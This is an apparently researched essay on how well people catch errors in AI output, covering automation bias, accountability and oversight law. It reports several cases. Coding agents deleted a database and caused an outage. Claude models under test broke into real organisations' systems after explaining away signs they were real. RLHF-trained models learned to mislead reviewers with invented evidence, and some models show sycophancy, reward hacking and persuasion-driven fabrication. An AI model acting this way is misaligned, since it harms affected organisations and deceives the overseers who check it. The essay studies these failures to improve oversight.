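Some reviewers catch most errors. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examines 217 medical notes that doctors at two American health care organizations dictated in 2016. Software transcribed the recordings, professional transcriptionists edited the text, and the doctors reviewed and signed the result. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

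| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 7.8% | 21 |

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, who removed about 91% of the significant errors. The doctors then removed about half of what was left. Many clinics that use AI to write notes today have only the doctor's check.

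The transcriptionists also had advantages that few reviewers of AI output have. Editing was their whole job, and they could check the software's text against the original recording. That text contained about 38 errors per note, too many for anyone to assume it was right.

Doctors also did well in a smaller study. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six emergency doctors in Seoul AI-drafted discharge notes for 50 cases. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the doctors removed the error, and the least experienced doctor left it in. The researchers hadn't planted the error, so this was a more natural test than most.

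But it was a single error, and the doctors had the unusual advantage of having written notes for the same 50 cases by hand in a session that ended about an hour earlier. Someone who has just written up a patient's treatment is likely to notice if another note adds a splint that wasn't part of it. A doctor who saw the patient that morning might notice it too, but a clerk who opens a stranger's pension file has no such memory.

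Independent doctors rated the edited notes slightly lower than the untouched drafts for completeness and correctness, but higher for conciseness. The raters often disagreed about correctness, so this is weak evidence that editing introduced new errors.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it was present in half of the images, and 30% of the time when it was present in only 1%.

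Researchers have proposed that people miss rare targets partly because they require stronger evidence before reporting one and decide more quickly that there is nothing to find. Eye-tracking studies also show that people often never look directly at the rare target. Expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it.

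If the same effect applies to AI output, reviewers should catch a smaller share of errors when the assistant makes fewer of them. The experiments with known errors fit that prediction, as does the trial of lung pathologists by Guo and colleagues:

| Experiment | What people checked | How much was wrong | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Emissions figures | 4 of 7 | 31–82%, depending on the error |
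| Biro and colleagues | Replies to patients | 4 of 18 | 33% |
| Guo and colleagues | Predictions from lung slides | 2.3% | 22% |
| Anthropic | Commands from a coding agent | One planted per session | 14% |

This is only suggestive, because the tasks differ in many other ways. A mixed-up digit is easier to see than a wrong diagnosis, however often either occurs. A proper test would give people the same drafts to review and vary only the share that contain errors. Most research on rare targets also uses images, and reading a letter for mistakes may work differently.

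### Attention fades

When errors are rare, reviewers can miss them from the start of a session. Vigilance decline is a separate problem, in which people detect less the longer they watch. Bainbridge's half-hour limit came from experiments on this decline. Many of them used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, so a few seconds of inattention were enough to miss one. A draft letter stays on the screen until the clerk deals with it, so a lapse should matter less, but only if the clerk has some reason to look again.

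The two problems may share a cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analyzed data from 60 people who each did 1,420 short searches for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in half of the searches for some participants and in a tenth for the others. After one in four searches, the computer asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed the T more often when it was rare, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of that difference. Mind wandering was self-reported, and the researchers couldn't assign anyone to daydream, so other explanations are possible. But it makes sense that people's minds would wander during a long run of uneventful searches.

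The catch rate in Anthropic's study could have fallen because testers grew tired or bored, or because they learned to expect harmless commands. Both effects would be stronger after a tester had approved 50 harmless commands than at the start. An experimenter could separate them by planting dangerous commands at different rates and varying when they appear.

### Fluent text and missing text

Clumsy writing can alert a reader to an error. In the notes that Zhou and colleagues examined, the software had written "cereal" for "serial" and "an Academy" for a Toyota Camry, mistakes a reader would likely notice. But it had also changed "disagreed" to "did agree" in a sentence about a patient's response to a recommendation, and that sentence still read naturally.

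Language models seldom write nonsense, so more of their errors are likely to resemble the second kind. O'Kane and colleagues found that AI-written notes read fluently but can contain mistakes serious enough to change a patient's treatment. Reviewers scored these notes higher for organization and readability than for accuracy. Good writing may plausibly hide errors. NEJM Clinician used the phrase "fluency trap" when introducing the trial in Pakistan, but that trial didn't test fluency. To test this, an experiment would have to put the same mistake in a polished draft and a clumsy one and compare how many people caught it in each.

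Omissions, like the missing appeal deadline, are hard to catch because they leave nothing on the page to check. In one of the dictated notes, a doctor prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours "as needed" for pain. The software dropped the words for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put them back. Dropped words made up 35% of all errors in the software's text and 41% of those in the signed notes, so they survived review slightly more often than other errors.

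Omissions also seem to be more common than inventions in AI-written notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite rates of 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted and 1.47% of note sentences invented, though the different bases make these rates only roughly comparable. About 17% of the omissions were serious enough to cause major harm, compared with 44% of the inventions.

An omission from a draft is not always a mistake. Song and colleagues found omissions in six of their 50 drafts. When the six doctors wrote notes for those cases by hand, they left out the same item 21 times out of 36, so those details may have been too minor to include. To count omissions fairly, researchers need to list in advance what each document must contain.

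### More output than people can check

Even attentive reviewers have limited time, and an assistant can increase the amount of work to check far faster than an organization can hire people to check it. The most extreme figures come from software companies. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as they had on average in 2024. Its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Both figures are from a Chinese news brief, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). One quarter earlier, engineers were contributing about eight times as much code as in 2024, according to The Decoder.

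If someone could properly check one engineer's daily code in 20 minutes in 2024, checking 45 times as much at the same speed would take 15 hours. The amount of code is a crude measure, since some of it is routine and automatic tests can check part of it. The filing's figures don't show how much of the code people read. But no plausible increase in reading speed would let one person check all of it as carefully as before.

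Reviewers who are short of time can check some of the output carefully or all of it quickly. Suppose a clerk in the pensions office catches 40% of wrong drafts when there is time to read them, but the number of drafts triples and the time for review stays the same. If the clerk reads a third of them carefully and approves the rest unread, the catch rate across all drafts falls to about 13%, even though the clerk is as skilled and attentive as before. Skimming every draft might catch more errors or fewer, but it would probably catch most mismatched names and few misapplied rules.

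### How a lower catch rate can go with fewer errors

A more accurate assistant can make its reviewers less effective. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The rare-target effect, people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare, also suggests this. This doesn't mean that an office should prefer a less accurate assistant.

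Wolfe's figures show why, if we apply them to 1,000 drafts instead of 1,000 images. If half the drafts contain an error and the reviewer misses 7% of the errors, 35 faulty drafts get through. If 1% contain an error and the reviewer misses 30%, three get through. The reviewer misses a much larger share of the errors in the second case, but the office sends out over 90% fewer faulty drafts.

A smaller improvement in the assistant's accuracy can let more of its errors through. In the first pensions office, the assistant got 5% of letters wrong and the clerk caught 40% of those, so 3% of all letters went out with the assistant's error in them. If a new version gets 4% wrong and the clerk, trusting it more, catches only 20% of those, the share rises to 3.2%. If the new version gets 2% wrong, the share is at most 2%, even if the clerk catches nothing. The share always falls, whatever the new catch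 rate, if the assistant's error rate drops by a larger percentage than the clerk used to catch, which here is 40%. These figures leave out false corrections, which would probably also fall as the clerk came to trust the drafts.

By the same arithmetic, a very low catch rate gives little protection. If people stop 13.6% of an agent's dangerous commands, switching to an agent that proposes 14% fewer would prevent about as many accidents without human approval, assuming the commands are equally harmful. But an organization may keep a reviewer mainly to catch the one command in a million that would delete every pension record. It would then need to measure the catch rate for that type of command by planting some, because almost none will occur naturally.

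## Which mistakes enter before anyone reviews the output?

Planting a wrong letter among the drafts can show whether a clerk would notice it, but not whether the clerk would notice a mistake in the table of rates, because the clerk checks the drafts against that table. People make dozens of decisions about the assistant before the first draft appears, and a mistake in any of them is a latent failure in Reason's sense.

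In the pensions office, these mistakes might include:

| What people set up | A possible mistake | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Keep letters short" leads the assistant to drop the appeal deadline | A pensioner wants to appeal |
| Source documents | The folder still contains last year's rates | A case depends on a rate that has changed |
| Permissions | An agent that only needs to read records can also delete them | The agent misinterprets a request to "clear" a case |
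| Default settings | Letters go out after an hour unless a clerk objects | The clerk is in a meeting |
| Test environment | The test copy uses the real mail system | Somebody tries it out with real addresses |
| Ratings used in training | Raters preferred answers that sounded sure | The assistant is wrong about a rule |

The office can check everything in this table except the ratings. The company that trained the model collected the ratings long before the office bought it, and every other customer gets the same model.

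### One slip or the same mistake every time

If a clerk mistypes one widow's pension, one letter is wrong. But when somebody loads an outdated rate for widows' pensions into the assistant, the error repeats in every letter that uses it. Suppose 10 of the 250 letters the office sends each month use that rate. The clerk will notice the error only if they happen to remember the new rate. If that happens with one in 50 of these letters, an average of 49 wrong letters will go out first, over about five months.

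Checking the table would prevent more wrong letters than reading the letters more carefully. An average of 49 wrong letters now go out before a clerk catches the mistake. If the clerks remembered the new rate twice as often, the average would fall to 24, but they would have to read every letter that closely for two and a half months. If a colleague instead spent a quarter of an hour comparing the table with the official one before anyone loaded it, and had a 70% chance of spotting the mistake, the average would fall to about 15, with no extra work on the letters.

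An agent can do all the damage at once, as Knight Capital's badly installed program did. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified the live system as one it could safely delete. It erased the site, including a database with years of course data, which Grigorev later recovered with help from Amazon's support staff.

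Grigorev had also let the agent make the changes without approval, and later blamed that decision for removing the safety checks. An approval step might have saved the database, but most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved the dangerous command they saw. If the laptop's settings had been corrected, no one would have needed to notice the problem.

### The outdated wiki at Amazon

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week. In one of them, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused the failures.

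The newspaper reported that an internal Amazon note linked a "trend of incidents" to several factors, including "Gen-AI assisted changes". It also reported a new rule that a senior engineer must sign off on such changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). The note mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that someone deleted the note's reference to AI before the meeting it was written for.

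Amazon replied publicly that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It said an engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not identify the incident, so there is no good reason to assume it was the six-hour outage, which the company had blamed on a software code deployment. Amazon also denied introducing any new approval rule.

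The two accounts contradict each other about the sign-off rule, and outsiders can't tell which is right without the internal documents. They conflict less about AI's role, because the note covered a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply covered about a week. Whoever deleted the reference may have been correcting a mistake or removing an embarrassing finding. Amazon sells AI tools and encourages its engineers to use them, so it had an interest in playing down their role, but it also says the newspaper corrected some of its first claims.

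Even if Amazon's account is entirely right, the mistake began well before the engineer acted:

1. Somebody let a wiki page go out of date.
2. The AI tool drew on that page and produced wrong advice.
3. The engineer followed the advice.
4. Amazon's systems let the resulting error spread further than it should have.

Amazon called this a "user error" with a cause "unrelated to AI". It has a point, because an engineer who read the old page directly could have made the same mistake. But the tool may have made the mistake more likely. A wiki page often shows its last edit date, and experienced colleagues may know which pages to ignore. Advice that a tool infers from the page may lack these warnings, and every engineer who asks a similar question may get it. It would help to know whether the engineer could see where the advice came from.

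Amazon had described an earlier outage in similar terms. In December 2025, engineers at its cloud business let Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, make changes that led to an outage, the Financial Times reported. Amazon blamed the engineer involved having broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", according to The Stack. Employees said AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them and the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, according to Futurism.

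Excess permissions matter more when an agent can use them, even if, as Amazon argued, the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. An agent looking for a way to finish its task might delete a system on its first day, which an engineer with the same permissions might not consider in years. Amazon's own remedy changed the set-up rather than the engineer, by requiring peer review for access to live systems.

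### Tests with an open door

AI companies test whether new models could carry out cyberattacks, usually by having them attack a made-up company on a closed network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the connection open without either company knowing.

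The error lasted for months. Anthropic found the three incidents in July 2026, but the earliest dated from April, and a fourth, found in August, had happened in January. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

Irregular's test set-up affected three of the best-known AI developers. Models from OpenAI and Meta also got into outside systems during its tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In one scenario, the made-up target happened to have the same name as a real website.

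Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had reason to think everything they met was simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic still called the configuration error the proximate cause and believed the incidents would not have happened on a properly closed network. But it now also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing their task recklessly.

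The best evidence for this comes from a test of a model called Claude Mythos 5. Investigators took the responses the model had received from outside systems during the test and showed them one at a time to separate copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system, but during the test the model had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1% of its steps. When the investigators replayed parts of the test, stronger hints that the internet was real didn't clearly change the model's behavior. It mostly backed off only when a message stated outright that the internet was real.

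Other models reacted differently to the same kind of setup error. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realized its target was real, although it carried on in most reruns from earlier points. The open connection alone doesn't easily explain these differences. Anthropic was investigating its own product, and METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, has agreed to investigate separately.

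People's earlier decisions may also have affected how Mythos 5 behaved. Anthropic had trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible instead of working around a legitimate obstacle. Early evidence suggested these exercises might make the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake, though it found no single root cause for the behavior.

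The wording of the instructions was another weakness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves the connection open by mistake, the second sentence becomes false and may mislead the model, but the first still applies. For the same reason, the pensions office should tell its agent not to change bank details, even if the office believes the agent can't.

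Instructions can also leave too much out. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools. It specified which networks they could attack but not what they could do on the open internet. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models then took two unsanctioned actions involving outside services, and that the institute thinks the missing instruction may have contributed.

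### How raters' mistakes get into a model

Developers commonly use human feedback to train language models. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The raters' mistakes therefore affect the scoring of answers they never saw. Unrelated mistakes partly cancel out when there are many ratings, but shared ones don't. If most raters prefer a confident answer when they have no time to check the facts, the language model learns to sound confident.

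In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model based on human judgments. They then gave 35 people three minutes per question to decide whether the model's answer was right. After the training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after.

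Their catch rate fell from 59% to about 35%. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Nobody intended this, and training didn't reward the model for misleading people as such. A parallel experiment with computer programs had a similar result, but there the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests that stood in for human judgment.

Those models are now several generations old, and people with more than three minutes might have caught more errors. But the experiment shows that an assistant's training can affect how well reviewers later catch its errors. If raters and reviewers overlook the same kinds of errors, training on the ratings can leave more of those errors in the output that reviewers check.

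*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, at least when training pressure is weak. The researchers then used public reward models to score replies to questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies per question. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions.

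For the rest, which were most of the questions, the correcting replies scored higher. When the researchers repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement with the user's error rose for the first group of questions and fell for the others. Human feedback can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on what the raters preferred for that kind of question.

Developers may not notice when the ratings are bad. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details of the answer they had rejected. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, but 91% isn't an error rate for real ratings, because nobody normally swaps the answers.

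Wu also reversed some of the choices in a standard set of ratings before training reward models on them. Reversing 10% lowered the usual measure of accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to alarm most developers. Reversing half made the ratings worthless, and picking the answers the reward model scored highest then worked no better than picking at random. Yet the scores of the picked answers kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the selection was working.

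Mistakes can also enter after the raters have finished. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ratings. Correcting the bug changed which answer counted as better in nearly half of the examples. People found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset was released.

Developers can avoid relying on raters' opinions by training a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, but people often write the answer keys. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 tasks from a popular collection in which a model must turn questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 (62%). Across five models, training on the uncorrected tasks gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

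Zhu and Kang found labeling errors in earlier studies that had suggested wrong answers in the training data did little harm. At least 16% of the answers those researchers had labeled "incorrect" were right, which made the models trained on them look better than they should have.

People who check training material can miss errors, just as people who review a model's output can. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in use longer.

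A model rewarded only for winning people over can learn to invent far more claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for changing a listener's belief. In one test with a stubborn listener, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. An office that chose its pensions assistant by customer satisfaction alone would be rewarding something similar, even if it didn't want a persuasive assistant.

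### Why reports stop at the last person

Investigators can easily stop at the last person involved, because the log shows who acted and when, and the damage followed directly. An outdated wiki page that contributed to the mistake may not have changed for a year. Blaming the last person also gives the organization an easy remedy, such as reminding staff to be careful, and lets it avoid questioning a product it sells or a decision its managers made.

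Amazon's statement gives user error as the cause, but it also mentions the wiki and the systems that let the error spread. Anyone sorting incidents by stated cause would record this one as "user error" and leave out the wiki. Such counts probably understate set-up errors, though finding out by how much would require reinvestigating a sample of incidents.

Reports don't always blame the last person. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, names the misconfigured test environment. Anthropic's July report put most of the weight on the set-up and too little on the models' behavior, which is nearly the opposite mistake from blaming the last person. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Investigators can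 stop too soon at any point in the chain if the explanation they find there seems sufficient.

Tracing a mistake back through its causes also has no natural stopping point. A wiki page went out of date, perhaps because a manager working within a budget gave nobody time to maintain it. A practical test is whether another competent person with the same information would probably have made the same mistake. If three clerks separately approve the same wrong amount, an error in the table of rates is a better explanation than carelessness by all three. If only one does, the office should find out what was different about that clerk's case or workload.

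The office can apply this test only if it records which documents the assistant used for a letter and what instructions and permissions the assistant had that day. If the office saves only the final letter and the name of the person who approved it, an investigator will have little to examine beyond what the clerk did.

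## Does making a person responsible for the output solve the problem?

Many organizations' main safeguard is to hold whoever approves an assistant's work responsible for it, and the approver's name is easy to record. One argument for this is that people who expect to justify a decision usually examine it more carefully. A clerk whose name is on a letter about a pensioner's payments has a reason to check the amount. Another argument is that if the amount is wrong, the pensioner needs somebody who can explain the mistake and put it right. The office also can't discipline an assistant the way it can retrain or dismiss a clerk.

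Somebody still needs to answer to the pensioner, even if the clerk catches no errors. The claim about motivation is a prediction about what share of errors people catch, and experimenters have been testing that prediction since the 1990s.

### Do accountable people check more?

The early experiments used simulated flights. Skitka's *Automation* gives fuller results for the 80-student experiment that Aviation Today described. The computer aid failed to mention six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although they knew that the instruments were always right. Overall, though, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, and those without it to about 84. Aviation Today reported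 that the students without the aid did better, but that is true only of the events where the aid failed.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that making people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced errors of omission and commission.

Airline pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make them more accountable and found no significant effect. Pilots already have strong reasons to avoid mistakes, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a smaller experiment in which 52 students identified targets with an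 aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) is a more recent test that used a task closer to office work, choosing job applicants with an AI dashboard. Some participants read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest got only general information. Those who read about errors checked more, and people who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants. The reminder about responsibility had no such effect. This doesn't contradict the flight experiments, because reading a sentence about responsibility is much weaker than having to defend a choice to a manager. However, some offices provide only a sentence in a policy document.

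Accountability can also make people reject good advice. In the experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed an AI's recommendations less when a human resources evaluator could see how much they relied on it. The drop was equivalent to rejecting about 14% of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted. If the AI is usually right, this raises the false correction rate.

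The effect of making people accountable depends partly on whom they answer to. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff, found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasize what their audience would accept over what was most accurate. Similarly, a clerk who answers to a manager with a backlog may learn to approve letters quickly.

### Giving the assistant a job title

Some companies now give AI agents names, job descriptions and a place on the organization chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary paper from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes how people check the work. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers they surveyed, 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organization chart.

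In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but the supposed author was an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. Managers could then request a further review. They earned money for the request if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost money if they had caught most of them.

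Among all 813 managers in the analysis, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no significant difference to any main outcome. It did make a difference among managers whose companies already listed AI agents. The following figures for that group add the estimated effects to the average for the AI tool:

| Managers at companies that list AI agents | AI tool | AI "employee" | Human employee |
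|---|---|---|---|
| Review score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Asked for further review | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% | About 0% |

The review score rewards finding errors and penalizes flagging things that are correct. The paper's estimates imply that the catch rate fell from about 39% with the AI tool to 32% with the AI employee, a relative drop of 18%. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports this 18% drop without mentioning that it applies to fewer than a quarter of the managers.

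If that share was the same in the final analysis, each version of the experiment had only about 60 such managers, and the shifts in blame are borderline statistically significant. Companies that list AI agents also differ from others in many ways. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI, and none produced the same pattern. The result is plausible, but it needs repeating with a larger group of these managers.

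Wiles described the extra requests for review as "kicking it down the road", according to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The paper's figures allow a kinder interpretation, because managers in this group became better at asking for help when they needed it. Their share of correct decisions about further review rose by about 17 percentage points. Someone who has missed most of the errors should ask a colleague to look, though catching them the first time would take less work.

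Wiles recommends that a named person own every agent and answer for its mistakes. That seems sensible, but the experiment compared labels and didn't test this recommendation. The results also give a reason not to expect too much from making someone responsible. At companies that didn't list agents, managers who reviewed the AI tool's documents assigned 62% of the responsibility to themselves and still caught only about 42% of the errors.

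### Paying people to find rare mistakes

Rewards and penalties for checking an AI assistant's work are less effective as the assistant improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI makes it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it.

Suppose a clerk needs five minutes to check a draft letter properly. If 5% of drafts are wrong, the clerk spends 100 minutes on checking for every wrong draft. If 0.5% are wrong, that rises to almost 17 hours. The penalty for missing an error would then have to be ten times as large to make each check equally worthwhile for the clerk.

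A clerk who skips the check may therefore be making a reasonable choice. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models checking as such a choice and shows mathematically that tiny differences in how well people can verify can lead to large differences in how much they check, even if nobody has automation bias. Raising the penalty could change the clerk's choice, but it would also discourage clerks from reporting their mistakes, and high-reliability organizations depend on those reports.

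### The nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when a system they barely control fails. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the nearest operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology. Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island, who could not see the water level they were supposed to manage.

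Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the aircraft returned control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, which is called a stall. The nose then rose so high that the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. American headlines focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them. This aircraft still had the old ones.

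The pilots made a basic mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover. Calling them a crumple zone draws attention to the people who designed the warning and scheduled the replacements, but it doesn't clear the pilots. Elish also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operators couldn't see the fault, and investigators had months to trace it to the software before the accidents became widely known.

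An "approve" button makes a clerk easier to blame, because afterwards it looks as if the clerk could have stopped the letter, even if they had only 30 seconds to read the draft. Amazon similarly blamed the user when it cited "user error" in the case of the outdated wiki.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms. Such a policy can make a flawed tool look acceptable without making it safer, because the agency can have an official approve each result and present that official as the safeguard. Green would require agencies to justify a tool and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it, and would then give the public a say.

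The first part of this argument is strong for reviewers who must catch rare mistakes quickly, but it isn't true of all review. The transcriptionists who edited dictated medical notes, for example, caught most of the serious errors. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test. A survey of policies can identify the assumptions behind the rules, but we would also need to know whether agencies would have rejected the same tools if the rules had not included a human safeguard.

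### Why keep a person anyway?

People often defend human review for reasons other than the share of errors it catches. Rules can't anticipate every case, and an official with discretion can notice that a pensioner's circumstances don't fit any of the categories. A person also has some claim to be heard by somebody who can understand their reasons and change the decision. This claim rests on dignity and fair procedure, and it would matter even if the official made slightly more mistakes than the machine.

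Appeals also solve part of the attention problem. In the first pensions office, about 40 of every 1,000 letters go out wrong. Suppose half of the people who get a wrong letter appeal, and so do 1% of those who get a right one. That makes about 20 justified appeals and 10 unjustified ones. A clerk who handles appeals finds an error in two letters out of three, and each pensioner has explained where to look. But appeals miss mistakes that benefit the pensioner and those the pensioner can't recognize. They also depend on the letter mentioning the appeal deadline.

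These arguments support giving a person real power over the decision rather than only requiring their signature. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* argues that this right should also apply when an official merely rubber-stamps the computer's result. Otherwise an agency could avoid the law by having someone approve whatever the computer produces.

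### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI that it classes as high-risk. That includes systems for screening job applicants and for deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

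1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
2. remain aware of automation bias, which the article names;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
5. stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

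Most of this is sensible, but Article 14 requires only that overseers be "enabled" to notice errors. A provider can do that without anyone finding out whether they notice them. The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, so a buyer should get some estimate of the assistant's error rate, but not of how many errors a reviewer will catch or how many correct outputs a reviewer will spoil.

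The duty on automation bias is similarly modest, since overseers need only be able to stay aware of it. Kupfer and colleagues' result suggests that a warning about errors can help. But faulty advice misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their training.

The draft law mentioned automation bias, so Walter (2023) overstated the problem by writing in a policy brief that the draft gave no consideration to human error in supervising AI. Walter also proposed that lawmakers rely on human oversight only where there is proof that it prevents harm in the case at hand. This would be a good rule for reviewers whose job is to catch errors, but it would not justify abolishing appeals.

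Under the Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, these duties were to begin on August 2, 2026 in areas such as hiring and public benefits, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

### When responsibility can work

Making a person responsible can improve checking only if that person is able to check, and most reviewers lack the time. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn careful review into routine acceptance. If the pensions office sends 250 letters a month and a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all takes about 42 hours. If the manager schedules only ten hours, the clerk can properly check 60 letters, and the manager should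 answer for the other 190.

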